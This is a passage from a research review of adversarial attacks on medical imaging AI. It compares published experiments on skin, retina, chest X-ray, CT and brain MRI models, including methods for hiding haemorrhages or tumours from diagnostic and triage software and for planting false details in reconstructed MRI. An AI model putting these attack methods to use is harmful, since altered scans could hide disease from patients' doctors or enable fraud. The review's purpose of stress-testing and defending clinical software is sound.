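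Po-Hao Chen of the Cleveland Clinic led work on a 2025 imaging security guide on preparing for data breaches and ransomware, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. American authorities counted 725 such incidents in 2024. Kelly's and Chen's priorities fit the sceptics' ranking, though neither was comparing ransomware with perturbations.

Another speaker at the congress, Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno, described a motive other than insurance for secretly altering images. In his scenario, an extortionist corrupts a small share of a hospital's data and demands payment for a list of what is fake. The extortionist could use perturbations, but cruder alterations could also work.

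### A test that needs no attacker

Lungren thought the fraud scenarios were far-fetched, but he saw an urgent need to test medical AI more rigorously before release, including for adversarial attacks. People who take this view see perturbations mainly as a way to find out how a model fails.

Paschali and colleagues designed their 2018 experiments with that aim. They trained three networks to sort photographs of skin lesions into ten classes, using half of a collection of 1,300 images for training and the rest for testing. They trained another three to outline brain structures on MRI, using 27 scans and keeping about a fifth of them for testing. They built all their attacks on substitute models. They used FGSM and two other methods on the skin photographs, and on the MRI scans they used three versions of an attack on outlining software.

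The table shows average results on the original images, on copies with random noise and on the adversarial copies. The skin results are accuracies. The brain results are Dice scores, which measure how well two outlines overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Task | Network | Original | Noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | InceptionV3 | 71.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% |
| Skin | InceptionV4 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% |
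| Skin | MobileNet | 80.0% | 64.7% | 56.4% |
| Brain | SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| Brain | U-Net | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
| Brain | DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

U-Net and DenseNet best illustrate the argument. A hospital that compared them only on ordinary scans would find no difference, but DenseNet scored 0.21 higher under attack. InceptionV4 and MobileNet were also nearly equal on original images but seven percentage points apart on adversarial ones. The small drop in InceptionV3's score, which Paschali and colleagues also highlight, is less impressive because the model started ten points behind InceptionV4 and finished about level with it.

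The averages don't show how widely the attacks differed in effect. FGSM reduced MobileNet's accuracy to between 21% and 34%, depending on which network the images came from, while the other two methods left it between 66% and 74%. The lowest result is therefore a better guide to the worst case than the average.

The most damaging attack on the brain scans was designed to make the software label everything as background, much as an attacker might erase a stroke lesion from its output. This attack lowered DenseNet's score to between 0.42 and 0.60, while the score stayed around 0.8 when the attack was designed only to enlarge one structure. However, the task was to outline brain structures rather than detect strokes, and only five or six scans were available for testing, so these figures do not predict how stroke software would perform.

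Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, explain how a hospital could use such tests. They trained a U-Net to outline the liver on CT. The model performed well on ordinary test images, but FGSM visibly spoiled its outline on an example scan. They argue that perturbations reveal how software behaves in extreme cases, even if nobody would attack it. They think a real attacker is unlikely to have the weights of a commercial product. The vendor has them, though, and can easily run a white-box test.

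In their proposal, the vendor documents which perturbations it tested and the results. The hospital uses this information in a risk analysis method borrowed from radiation therapy. Staff map each step of the clinical process, estimate how likely it is to fail, and trace the consequences for the patient. For a haemorrhage detector, one possible failure is that the software doesn't flag a bleed and the scan waits in the ordinary queue. The hospital might respond by setting a time limit for reading every suspected stroke scan, whether or not the software flags it.

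The hospital cannot use an adversarial test to estimate how likely that failure is. Finlayson and colleagues note that a computed perturbation has almost no chance of arising by accident. The test therefore helps predict everyday reliability only if models that resist perturbations also perform better despite ordinary problems such as noise or an unfamiliar scanner.

The results from Paschali and colleagues give this idea some support, though six networks are too few to settle the question. The three skin networks rank in the same order by performance lost to noise as by performance lost to attacks. Among the brain networks, DenseNet lost the least to both, but SegNet lost far more than U-Net to noise and slightly less to attacks.

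### Where the views part

The size of the effect is disputed only for attackers who lack the model's weights. Mercolli and colleagues warn that even a fully black-box attack can be quite effective, because adversarial inputs made using one model can transfer to another. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* leaves transfer between independently trained models, hospitals and scanners to future work. This gap matters for judging the security threat, but not for a vendor testing its own model, since the vendor has the weights.

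The fraud argument does not apply easily to stroke. Doctors usually treat a stroke before an insurer reviews the claim, so a dishonest hospital could wait and alter a copy of the scan afterwards. The insurer would lose money, but the patient's emergency treatment would not change. An attacker who made triage software miss a bleed during the emergency would need a different motive, such as sabotage or extortion. The case for quality testing applies more directly, because hospitals need to know how stroke software fails whether or not anyone attacks it.

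Van Ginneken and Finlayson also disagree about how well hospitals protect their images. Van Ginneken describes medical data as better protected than most other data. Finlayson and colleagues write that medicine has no universally shared way to verify that a message is intact. Some hospitals may fit the first description and others the second, so settling the question requires testing real systems.

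The value of the doctor's check depends on the finding. Van Ginneken points out that people ignore a patch on a scan because it makes no sense there, and most doctors would presumably notice a large bleed whatever the software reported. Finlayson and colleagues worry about borderline cases, where even specialists disagree. Early infarcts are often borderline, so a doctor may have little reason to doubt a wrong result. The check may also weaken with time. AuntMinnieEurope warns that staff who rely on AI to read and flag scans get less practice at doing it themselves.

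Van Ginneken says that someone soon breaks each new defence, and Finlayson and colleagues also found no simple, general fix. But van Ginneken sees a productive field of research and expects attacks to become harder as networks improve, while Finlayson and colleagues want to protect the images themselves in the meantime.

Existing defences can also make a model less accurate on unaltered images. A stroke detector with such a defence could miss more strokes every day, even if no attack ever comes. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, which is what the two sides disagree about most.

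## How often attacked models fail in other diagnoses

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues supported their argument about fraud with an experiment in which adversarial inputs cut the accuracy of three diagnostic models from around 90% to 0%. One model detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. Each was a ResNet-50 network, already trained to recognise everyday photographs, that the researchers retrained on a public collection of medical images. Before the attacks, the retina and X-ray models performed about as well as the published systems they imitated, while the skin model was somewhat weaker.

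The main attack was PGD with 20 steps and an ε of 0.02, or about five shades of grey out of 255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. For the black-box version, the researchers computed each perturbation on a separately trained network of the same design. They also made adversarial patches, each a single pattern computed to cause errors on any image, wherever it appeared. As a control, they pasted on patches made from real images that the model misclassified with very high confidence.

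The table shows accuracy.

| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The models' average confidence was 100% under white-box PGD attacks, compared with 90% to 96% on unaltered images. A hospital therefore could not rely on a low confidence score to reveal the attack.

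### Missed findings and false alarms

Because these models had only two possible answers, an accuracy of 0% means they classified every diseased image as healthy and every healthy image as diseased, so sensitivity and specificity were both zero. Most other accuracy figures don't show which kind of error the attack caused. For example, the 15.1% for X-rays under black-box PGD doesn't show how many collapsed lungs the model missed.

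The invented haemorrhage detector from the first section read scans from 100 patients, caught 18 of 20 bleeds and raised four false alarms. Suppose one attacker alters only the scans that show a bleed, another alters only the scans that don't, and both succeed every time.

| Attack | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| Hides every bleed | 0% | 95% | 76% |
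| Raises an alarm for every patient without a bleed | 90% | 0% | 18% |

Judged by accuracy alone, the attack that hides every bleed looks mild, while the other looks severe even though the detector still catches 18 bleeds. False alarms can harm stroke patients in a different way, because a false report of bleeding might delay a clot-dissolving drug, but the doctor has a flagged scan to check.

The experiment by Finlayson and colleagues shows how high accuracy can hide missed findings. When they pasted patches from real images onto the X-rays, the model's accuracy was still 92.1%, but its AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. A model that ranks images almost at random can be 92% accurate only if one answer is much more common than the other. If most of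 the X-rays were normal, as seems likely, the model must have missed a large share of the collapsed lungs.

Most experiments alter both diseased and healthy images and try to make the model misclassify both. An attacker who wanted to hide disease would alter only the diseased images. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* calls attacks that aim for one particular kind of error "directional" and counts them among the most critical in medical imaging, giving the example of a malignant tumour that the model classifies as benign.

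### Cancer scans and everyday images

Another early experiment, published in 2022, used images of suspected cancers: 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI scans. For each kind of image, the researchers retrained VGG16, a standard network for everyday photographs, to decide whether a lesion was cancer. For comparison, they trained models on handwritten digits and small photographs of everyday objects. The attacks were white-box, and the researchers reported only accuracy.

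The table compares each model's error rate on unaltered images with its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.004, or about one shade of grey.

| Images | Accuracy, unaltered | Errors, unaltered | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 24.6% | 25.6% |
| Mammograms | 76.4% | 23.6% | 23.9% |
| Brain MRI | 93.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 0.9% | 99.0% |
| Everyday objects | 86.1% | 13.9% | 71.9% |

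On all three medical tasks, accuracy under attack almost equals the original error rate. The most likely explanation is that PGD reversed nearly every answer, which also made the wrong answers right. This would happen if the researchers computed the attack against the model's own answer instead of the correct label. In that case, the 25.6% accuracy on lung CT would come from reversed mistakes, not from resistance to the attack. The model would have missed nearly every cancer it had previously found.

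The strongest attacks fooled the medical models more than half the time at an ε below 0.004, but needed an ε above 0.01 to do the same for everyday objects and above 0.07 for digits. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that medical models are unusually sensitive, but the comparison has weaknesses. The digit images were probably much smaller than the medical ones, which alone makes a larger ε necessary. Two of the medical models were also wrong about a quarter of the time before any attack, so many of their correct answers may have been only narrowly correct. The researchers also rescaled the medical pixels to unit variance, and if they applied ε after that step, 0.004 is not a fraction of the pixel range.

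The researchers then retrained the models with adversarial training, using PGD images for half of each training batch. Accuracy on altered images rose by up to 42.9 percentage points on CT, 35.7 on mammograms and 73.2 on MRI. The benefit shrank as the attacker's ε grew. When they used too large an ε in training, the models failed to learn and did badly even on unaltered images.

Another result supports treating perturbations as a stress test. The researchers measured the smallest perturbation that changed the model's answer for each image, then removed the most sensitive fifth of the test images. Accuracy on the remaining unaltered images was 5.9 points higher for CT, 3.7 for mammograms and 5.2 for MRI, so the model had been wrong more often on the images whose answers were easiest to change. A hospital could use the same measurement to choose which images a radiologist should read without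 relying on the software.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, attacked a melanoma model whose developers had published its trained weights and a diabetic eye disease model based on published code. Using the developers' weights for the melanoma model partly addresses the concern that researchers who build their own models may build fragile ones. White-box PGD with a single step at ε = 2/255 cut accuracy from 87.5% to 10.8% for melanoma and from 89.0% to 19.0% for eye disease. Four steps at 4/255 cut both to 0%.

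Xu and colleagues also trained a separate network that can perturb a new image in one pass, without computing gradients for that image. On images the network had not trained on, it reduced the attacked model's accuracy to about 30% with a perturbation limit of 7 (apparently in 255ths of the pixel range) and about 22% with a limit of 11. PGD was more effective even at a smaller ε, but an attacker with many scans to alter might accept a weaker attack because it is faster.

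### COVID-19 on CT and chest X-rays

Li and Liu (2023), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attack*, reported that FGSM cut a COVID-19 detector's accuracy on 40 chest CT images from 80% to 0%. All of the additional errors were false alarms, because all 40 images came from patients without COVID-19. The researchers left out another 35 test images that showed COVID-19, so the result does not show how the attack affected sensitivity. The false alarms fit the motive the researchers had in mind, which was insurance fraud by people who make healthy lungs look infected to the software.

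The result is also limited evidence of false alarms, because accuracy reached 0% only at ε = 0.9, which lets a pixel change by nine-tenths of the range from black to white. At ε = 0.1, an alteration people could not see, the model classified 32 of the 40 images correctly, the same number as before the attack. At 0.3, people could see the alteration, and the model still classified 30 correctly. Li and Liu show an example of an image that fooled the model without looking different, but these totals are not evidence that invisible attacks lowered its overall accuracy.

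The model was a ResNet-50 that the researchers retrained on images from preprints, and it classified about 76% of unaltered images correctly. It is unclear why such a modest model withstood an ε five times that of the 2018 experiment. FGSM is a weak attack, but Ma and colleagues greatly reduced performance with it at 1/255, so its weakness is probably not the whole explanation.

The most informative results on missed findings come from a May 2026 audit of a chest X-ray model. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) retrained a DenseNet-121 network to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, then tested it on 50 images of each. A one-step white-box attack with an ε of 0.021 reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. They also reported results for each group separately, which show what kinds of errors the model made.

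| True condition | Correct before attack | Correct after attack |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 50 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Other pneumonia | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Normal | 39 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

The attack reduced the model's sensitivity for COVID-19 from 100% to 72%. The model labelled 13 of the 14 missed cases as another pneumonia and one as normal. Triage software that flagged any abnormal lung would therefore still have flagged 49 of the 50 patients, 13 of them with the wrong disease. Similarly, a haemorrhage detector that mistook one type of bleed for another would still flag the scan. The attack had a greater effect on normal images, where false alarms rose from 11 to 29. At most 15 images of other pneumonias could have been labelled normal.

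Gabriel and Yusuf trained their model on only 600 images, and it soon classified every training image correctly, which suggests that it had partly memorised them. With 150 test images, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy under attack is about 54% to 70%. The smallest perturbation they tried was 0.021, so the model might fail well below this value, which they call a critical threshold. A PGD attack at the same ε might also have reduced accuracy further.

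Image compression and differences between scanners can change pixels by about as much as an attack does, but this does not by itself mean that hospital software is already in danger. In the invented linear example, a computed perturbation moved the score 512 times as far as a random one of the same size. Compression isn't purely random and may cause errors, so its effect has to be measured directly.

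### Redrawn X-rays

An attacker can also redraw an X-ray with an image generator instead of adding a pattern to its pixels. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, published in August 2026, Pal and colleagues used a generator guided by a text prompt. They left the generator unchanged and adjusted the numerical form of the prompt until the redrawn image fooled the classifier. The method needs the classifier's gradients, so it is a white-box attack. They compared it with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

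One set of models was built to detect only atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses, and the other to detect 15 chest conditions at once. The table shows AUROC, and the paper gives no sensitivities.

| Task | Network | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Redrawn image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
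| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 15 conditions | DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 15 conditions | ResNet | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 15 conditions | EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The redrawn images did the most damage in every row, but this doesn't show that redrawing is the strongest possible attack. PGD did less damage than FGSM in three of the six rows, which suggests that the researchers could have tuned it better. The atelectasis models, especially EfficientNet, also performed poorly before the attacks.

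The individual examples include both missed and false diagnoses. The model labelled an X-ray with fluid around the lung as "no finding" after the FGSM and PGD attacks, and as emphysema after redrawing. All three attacks made the model miss another patient's lung abnormality. On three normal X-rays, PGD and redrawing produced false diagnoses, but FGSM did not.

In the 15-condition task, the attackers counted an attack as successful only when the model reported every condition that was present as absent. A success rate under that rule would have been more useful than the AUROC because it would have measured how often attacks made the model miss all the disease present.

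Redrawing an image may also remove signs of the disease. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the atelectasis task but for only 73.8% in the 15-condition task. In the other 26.2%, the generator may have changed the visible anatomy, so a model that changed its answer might have been correct. Readings from several radiologists would make the estimate more reliable.

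### Brain tumours on MRI

*Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (Deem, Goodman and colleagues, February 2026) is closer to stroke detection, at least in that it concerns the brain. It covers models that sort MRI images into three tumour types: glioma, meningioma and pituitary tumour. The researchers left out images without a tumour, so the models could not answer "normal", and every error is a wrong tumour type rather than a missed tumour. The paper reports only accuracy.

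The researchers built seven networks in three families. BrainNet is based on ResNet. The Dilation models are similar, but their filters sample pixels farther apart. BrainNeXt splits each layer into many parallel paths. They trained the networks on a public collection of about 4,000 images, either at full size (512 × 512 pixels) or shrunk to 160 × 160. For some of the 160 × 160 versions, they omitted the random flips and rotations that add variety to training images. They attacked each tested model with perturbations generated from that model and from the others, using FGSM with ε from 0.02 to 0.05 and PGD with ε = 0.03.

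The largest BrainNeXt model lost about 22 percentage points under white-box FGSM at ε = 0.03 on full-size images. Perturbations made on other networks affected it much less. It lost only about 0.1 points to those made with FGSM on a DenseNet, whereas BrainNet and the Dilation model lost 22 to 30 points to DenseNet attacks.

BrainNet and the Dilation model were most vulnerable to perturbations made on each other or on closely related models, particularly when trained on shrunk images without flips and rotations. Black-box FGSM at ε = 0.05 reduced accuracy to 60.0% for the Dilation model and 64.2% for BrainNet. Black-box PGD, with a smaller ε of 0.03 and 20 steps, reduced it to 60.4% and 58.4%, respectively. When the perturbations were made on BrainNeXt networks, both models stayed above 88% in the same PGD test. An attacker using a substitute model would therefore do far better if that model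 resembled the target.

Shrinking the images barely affected accuracy on unaltered scans, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the added weakness. The result is also the opposite of the linear example, in which fewer pixels make an attack harder. Image size evidently affects vulnerability in more than one way, perhaps because shrinking removes detail that the model would otherwise use. Burduja and colleagues' haemorrhage detector also shrinks its images, though only by half, and whether that makes it more fragile cannot be determined from the MRI results.

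Accuracies of around 60% are surprisingly high for such large perturbations, compared with the earlier experiments. The white-box attacks may have been weaker than necessary. With FGSM, perturbations generated from related networks hurt the Dilation model's performance about as much as those generated from the model itself, although an attacker who has the model's weights should have a clear advantage. Deem and colleagues also report an average black-box loss of about 40% in one PGD test, but the lowest accuracy they give for that test is 61.1%, so the average loss cannot have been 40 percentage points.

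### A high success rate from models that could not diagnose

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of 2026 results, but they are also the hardest to use. It covers 3,500 combinations of models, attacks and perturbation sizes (ε from 2/255 to 32/255) on tissue slides, skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. For convolutional networks, the success rate across all perturbation sizes stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% for white-box attacks and between 75.5% and 79.0% for black-box attacks. For vision transformers, a newer design that compares distant parts of an image, the black-box rate stayed above 91%.

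Curl and colleagues concluded that an attack's success has little to do with its size, but a simpler explanation for their results is that the models could not do the task. The models had been trained on everyday photographs, and the researchers did not retrain them on medical images. The paper does not report accuracy on unaltered images, and its success rate counts every image a model got wrong after the attack, including any it would have got wrong anyway. A model guessing at random among seven skin conditions would be wrong about 86% of the time even without an attack.

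If that explanation is right, the 91% transfer rate between vision transformers is not evidence about diagnostic software. A usable success rate would count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

### How far the results apply to hospital software

The white-box experiments are strong evidence that ordinary diagnostic networks are fragile. Different teams found severe failures on retinal, skin, X-ray, CT and MRI images, even in networks that were accurate on unaltered images. The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend on ε, the attack, and the mix of diseased and healthy images, and some come from only a few dozen test cases.

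The evidence from CT, the main scan in suspected stroke, is especially limited. It includes the lung nodule results, where the model was wrong a quarter of the time before the attack, and the COVID-19 results, where invisible changes to the images did not reduce accuracy. In a different kind of CT task, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports errors at ε = 0.01 in software that stands in for a human reader when engineers choose scanner settings.

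The diagnostic models in these experiments analyze one image at a time, whereas stroke software may combine a stack of slices. An attacker can change more pixels in a stack but also has to hide the finding on more slices, so single-image results could overstate or understate the risk.

None of the teams attacked a product that a regulator had cleared for hospital use. A vendor may have far more training data than a team with 600 X-rays, and its software may prepare images in ways that weaken a perturbation. But more data does not guarantee resistance, so only a test of the product itself would show whether it resists attack.

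The black-box results are more relevant to an outsider's attack, and they vary widely. Finlayson and colleagues got accuracies between 0.01% and 37.9% with PGD, but their substitute model had the same design as the target. In the brain tumour experiments, accuracy fell by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 35 percentage points, depending largely on which network generated the perturbation. An outsider who does not know the design of a hospital's stroke software cannot tell which of these results to expect.

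## What has been shown for stroke detection

A short search found no published experiment that tested adversarial perturbations on a stroke model. The search covered haemorrhage detectors, stroke classifiers for CT and software that outlines stroke lesions. It did not cover LVO detection or the scoring of early infarction, so one may exist. The closest evidence comes from attacks on software for other brain scans and from tests of stroke models for other purposes.

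In stroke research, "adversarial" can also describe a training method in which two networks compete and nobody alters a scan to cause an error. Islam, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2022), in *Ischemic Stroke Lesion Segmentation Using Adversarial Learning*, trained a U-Net to outline ischaemic lesions on CT perfusion scans. A second network learned to tell the U-Net's outlines from the correct ones, which pushed the U-Net to produce more realistic outlines.

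### Attacks on brain tumour outlines

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Deep Networks for Medical Image Segmentation*, attacked software that outlines brain tumours on MRI, a task similar to outlining an infarct. They used scans from 283 patients and kept a fifth for testing. Their main model was a 3D U-Net, which processes the whole scan at once and labels every point as background or one of three kinds of tumour tissue.

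The attacks were white-box, with an ε of 0.05. The researchers used FGSM, a ten-step version of it, and a targeted ten-step version designed to make the model label everything as dead or non-enhancing tumour. The table shows Dice scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Region | Unaltered | FGSM | Ten steps | Ten steps, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour core | 0.821 | 0.561 | 0.342 | 0.461 |
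| Enhancing tumour | 0.668 | 0.370 | 0.230 | 0.365 |
| Whole tumour | 0.748 | 0.549 | 0.393 | 0.486 |

The article is inconsistent about the whole-tumour score on unaltered scans, which another of its tables gives as 0.890. It also gives the size of each of the ten steps as 0.05, which could add up to far more than the intended limit. The preprint, *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019), gives 0.005, which is probably correct because the ten-step images differed from the originals by about as much as the FGSM images did.

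Even so, an ε of 0.05 is large. It is about 13 shades of grey out of 255, or two and a half times the limit Finlayson and colleagues used in 2018. Liu and colleagues describe the changes as barely discernible, but the ten-step images scored only 0.47 on a standard similarity measure, where identical images score 1. The experiment shows that outlining software can fail badly, but it does not show that the software fails under the very small perturbations that defeated many classifiers.

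A low Dice score also doesn't show whether the outline was too small or too large. Suppose a patient has 60 millilitres of penumbra and the software's outline scores 0.34. The software might have marked only 12 of the 60 millilitres, which is below the 15-millilitre cut-off for thrombectomy at the stroke centre described earlier, so the patient could be denied a useful procedure. Or it might have marked all 60 and another 233 millilitres of healthy tissue, which could lead to a pointless procedure.

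The targeted attack was designed to make outlining software label more of the scan as tumour. Someone who wanted to hide a stroke lesion would try to get the lesion labelled as background. Paschali and colleagues' most damaging attack on brain scans also targeted the background label, so there is some reason to expect that hiding a lesion from this software is feasible.

### From tumour MRI to stroke CT

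The basic method should also work against stroke software, which often uses the same kinds of network. An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients for a CT scan as easily as for an MRI scan. It is harder to predict how large the perturbation would need to be.

One reason is that stroke lesions can be very faint. The tumour software received four kinds of MRI image for each patient, including one taken after an injection of contrast agent, while stroke software may have only a plain CT. *Expert-level detection of acute intracranial hemorrhage on head computed tomography* (Kuo, Häne and colleagues, 2019) describes head CT as noisy and poor in contrast, and says that software must find tiny abnormalities in a large volume with near-perfect sensitivity. A model that relies on such weak evidence may give many strokes a score just above the threshold, and a very small perturbation could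 then make the model miss them.

The faintness of early infarcts also limits what counts as an adversarial perturbation. On the usual brain window, an ε of 0.05 allows changes of up to 4 HU. Brightening the whole penumbra by that much would be enough to hide it from the doctor as well as the software. If the increases and decreases balanced out across the penumbra, its average difference from healthy tissue would remain, and a doctor might still see it. A test on early infarcts would therefore have to report both ε and the change in the lesion's average density.

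Windowing also affects the calculation. A change of 1 HU is 1.25% of the range on the usual brain window but 12.5% on the special 8 HU window for early stroke. A narrow window makes faint infarcts easier to detect, but it magnifies a perturbation by the same factor. It also magnifies ordinary noise, so a model trained on narrow windows might learn to ignore small random changes, though this would not necessarily protect it against changes computed to mislead it.

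The third difference is that stroke software often bases its answer on many slices. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on this because they also attacked a 2D U-Net, which outlines the tumour one slice at a time. The table shows Dice scores before and after FGSM with an ε of 0.05.

| Region | 3D U-Net | 2D U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.890 → 0.676 | 0.804 → 0.607 |
| Tumour core | 0.826 → 0.467 | 0.701 → 0.481 |
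| Enhancing tumour | 0.670 → 0.380 | 0.629 → 0.444 |

The 3D network was more accurate on unaltered scans, but its accuracy fell more in every row of the table. Under attack, it was slightly worse than the 2D network at outlining the tumour core and clearly worse at outlining enhancing tumour. Using neighbouring slices evidently did not protect it, at least when the attacker could change all of them.

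A detector that checks slices separately might be harder to fool. Suppose it flags a scan if any slice looks positive, and an attack hides the bleed on 90% of slices, with independent success on each. The attack would completely hide only 35% of large bleeds that span ten slices, but 81% of small bleeds that span two. Small bleeds would therefore be the easiest to hide, and doctors are also more likely to overlook them.

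That protection depends on the attack failing on some slices. A white-box attack that works on every slice hides a large bleed as reliably as a small one. The protection also depends on how the software combines the slices. Burduja and colleagues' detector combines them with a second network, and an attacker with the weights can compute gradients through both networks. If a model averages features across the scan, the attacker can even lower its score by altering slices that don't show the lesion.

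LVO detectors differ most from the systems tested in these experiments. The e-CTA software, for example, processes the scan in several steps besides running a neural network, and each step might weaken a perturbation or give the attacker another point to attack. The tumour and chest X-ray results do not show which effect would be greater.

A direct test would be straightforward, at least for haemorrhage. Deem and colleagues' tumour classifiers had no "normal" category, but *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* used 7,023 brain MRI images sorted into "healthy" and "tumour", so its model's errors can include missed tumours. The researchers attacked only images that the model had classified correctly and stopped each attack when the classification changed. Someone could apply the same procedure to haemorrhage CT using Burduja and colleagues' published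 code, and count how many previously detected bleeds the software missed at each ε.

### False details in reconstructed MRI

An attacker could also interfere before the image exists. An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across the image, and software reconstructs the image from them. To shorten the scan, hospitals may measure only some of the frequencies, and a neural network can help fill in the rest.

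In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) perturbed the raw data so that the reconstructed image would contain a false detail, a short white line in the centre. Their program adjusted the perturbation over 150 steps so that the area around the line would match a version with the line drawn in and the rest of the image would stay the same. They attacked two published networks, a U-Net and a VarNet, on knee and brain scans.

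When the researchers converted the raw brain data into images without a neural network, the original and perturbed versions were almost identical. After the U-Net reconstructed them, their average similarity was only 0.68, where 1 means identical. The VarNet was much more stable on brain scans, with a similarity of 0.98. The false detail often caused further distortions elsewhere, which on brain scans tended to look like nonexistent sulci (grooves in the brain's surface).

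The researchers judged success by how well the program met its two goals, by image-quality measures, and by inspecting examples themselves. They did not ask radiologists to diagnose the reconstructed scans. They also concluded that ordinary noise could easily cause such false details, but they had computed their perturbations, and a random change of the same size can have a far smaller effect.

The experiment did not involve stroke, and the attack added a feature instead of hiding one. The same method accepts any target image, so in principle an attacker could choose one that shows healthy tissue where there is a lesion. A doctor would then see the false image too, as with CT-GAN, a program that adds or removes lung tumours on finished CT scans. The attacker would need access to the raw data before reconstruction, which makes this close to the one kind of tampering van Ginneken said would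 worry him.

Buğday and colleagues describe CT reconstruction as the same type of mathematical problem as MRI reconstruction, but they tested only MRI. Since most patients with suspected stroke get a CT scan first, a similar experiment on raw CT data would be more informative for emergency care.

### Stroke models tested for other reasons

Xu, Yao and Qian (2026), in *Robust slice-level stroke classification in non-contrast head CT*, trained a model to give stable answers when a CT slice looks slightly different. During training, they made two versions of each slice, for example with different window settings or added noise, and penalised the model if its answers differed. They also discouraged it from relying on irrelevant features such as the bright edge of the skull.

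The main collection contained 6,653 slices: 4,428 without stroke, 1,131 with ischaemia and 1,094 with bleeding. Accuracy on the test slices was 98.2%, compared with 94.1% for the same basic network without the additional training methods. The researchers used ordinary slices and ran no attack, so "robust" in the title does not mean the model resists adversarial perturbations.

The 98.2% figure may be too high. Xu, Yao and Qian say they kept the proportions of each diagnosis similar when they divided the slices into training and test sets, but they don't say whether they kept each patient's slices together. If slices from the same patient were in both sets, the model had an easier test than it would face in a hospital. At least one of the paper's figures for F1 score, precision and recall must also be wrong, because the F1 score is an average of the other two, and the reported 98.05% is higher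 than both.

An accuracy of 98.2% on 665 test slices means about a dozen mistakes. Most of the model's high-confidence mistakes were strokes it classified as normal. The researchers suggest that these lesions were faint, small or blurred, or lay near the skull, where artefacts are common. In a second, smaller dataset with only two classes, most of the high-confidence mistakes were false alarms.

Training on random changes might give a model some protection against an attack. Liu and colleagues trained one tumour model with random noise, and it withstood FGSM better than the ordinary model but worse than every model that had adversarial training. The stroke model might show a similar partial benefit, but confirming this would require testing it on computed perturbations.

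Fontanella's (2024) doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Region-based Deep Learning Methods to Enhance Subtle Lesion Detection*, came closer to an attack. Using routine CT scans from the Third International Stroke Trial (IST-3), Fontanella trained a model to classify scans as showing an ischaemic lesion on the left, on the right, on both sides or not at all. He then altered scans until the model's classification changed, to find out which parts of the image affected it.

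He did this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. His program searched for a new code *z* that made the following sum as small as possible:

L(D(z), t) + α · ‖z − E(x)‖₁

Here x is the original scan, E(x) is its code, z is the new code, and D(z) is the image rebuilt from z. L measures how far the model's answer is from the chosen answer t. The second term keeps z close to E(x), and α sets how strongly. The first term is the same as in a targeted attack, but this method limits the change to the code rather than to each pixel, so the altered image may contain a visibly different lesion.

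Fontanella wanted the lesion to change, because the difference between the original and altered images then showed its location. The point of greatest difference fell in the correct one of six brain regions in 65% of cases, compared with 61% for the best competing method. He used these difference maps in a new model, which also appears in a separate paper, *ACAT* (2023). *ACAT* acknowledges that similar methods can produce both adversarial images and this kind of explanation. The work shows that gradient methods can be run on real stroke CT scans, but it does not measure how easily someone could fool the model with a change that leaves the lesion visible.

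The thesis tests robustness, but only to random noise. Fontanella added noise to the scans and measured how much the signals inside each network varied. In the sixth of seven layers, the variance rose from about 3 to 5,958 in the ordinary model and from 0.05 to 12 in the new one. The new model's signals were much steadier, but the test did not directly measure how many diagnoses would change under attack.

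### What software misses without an attack

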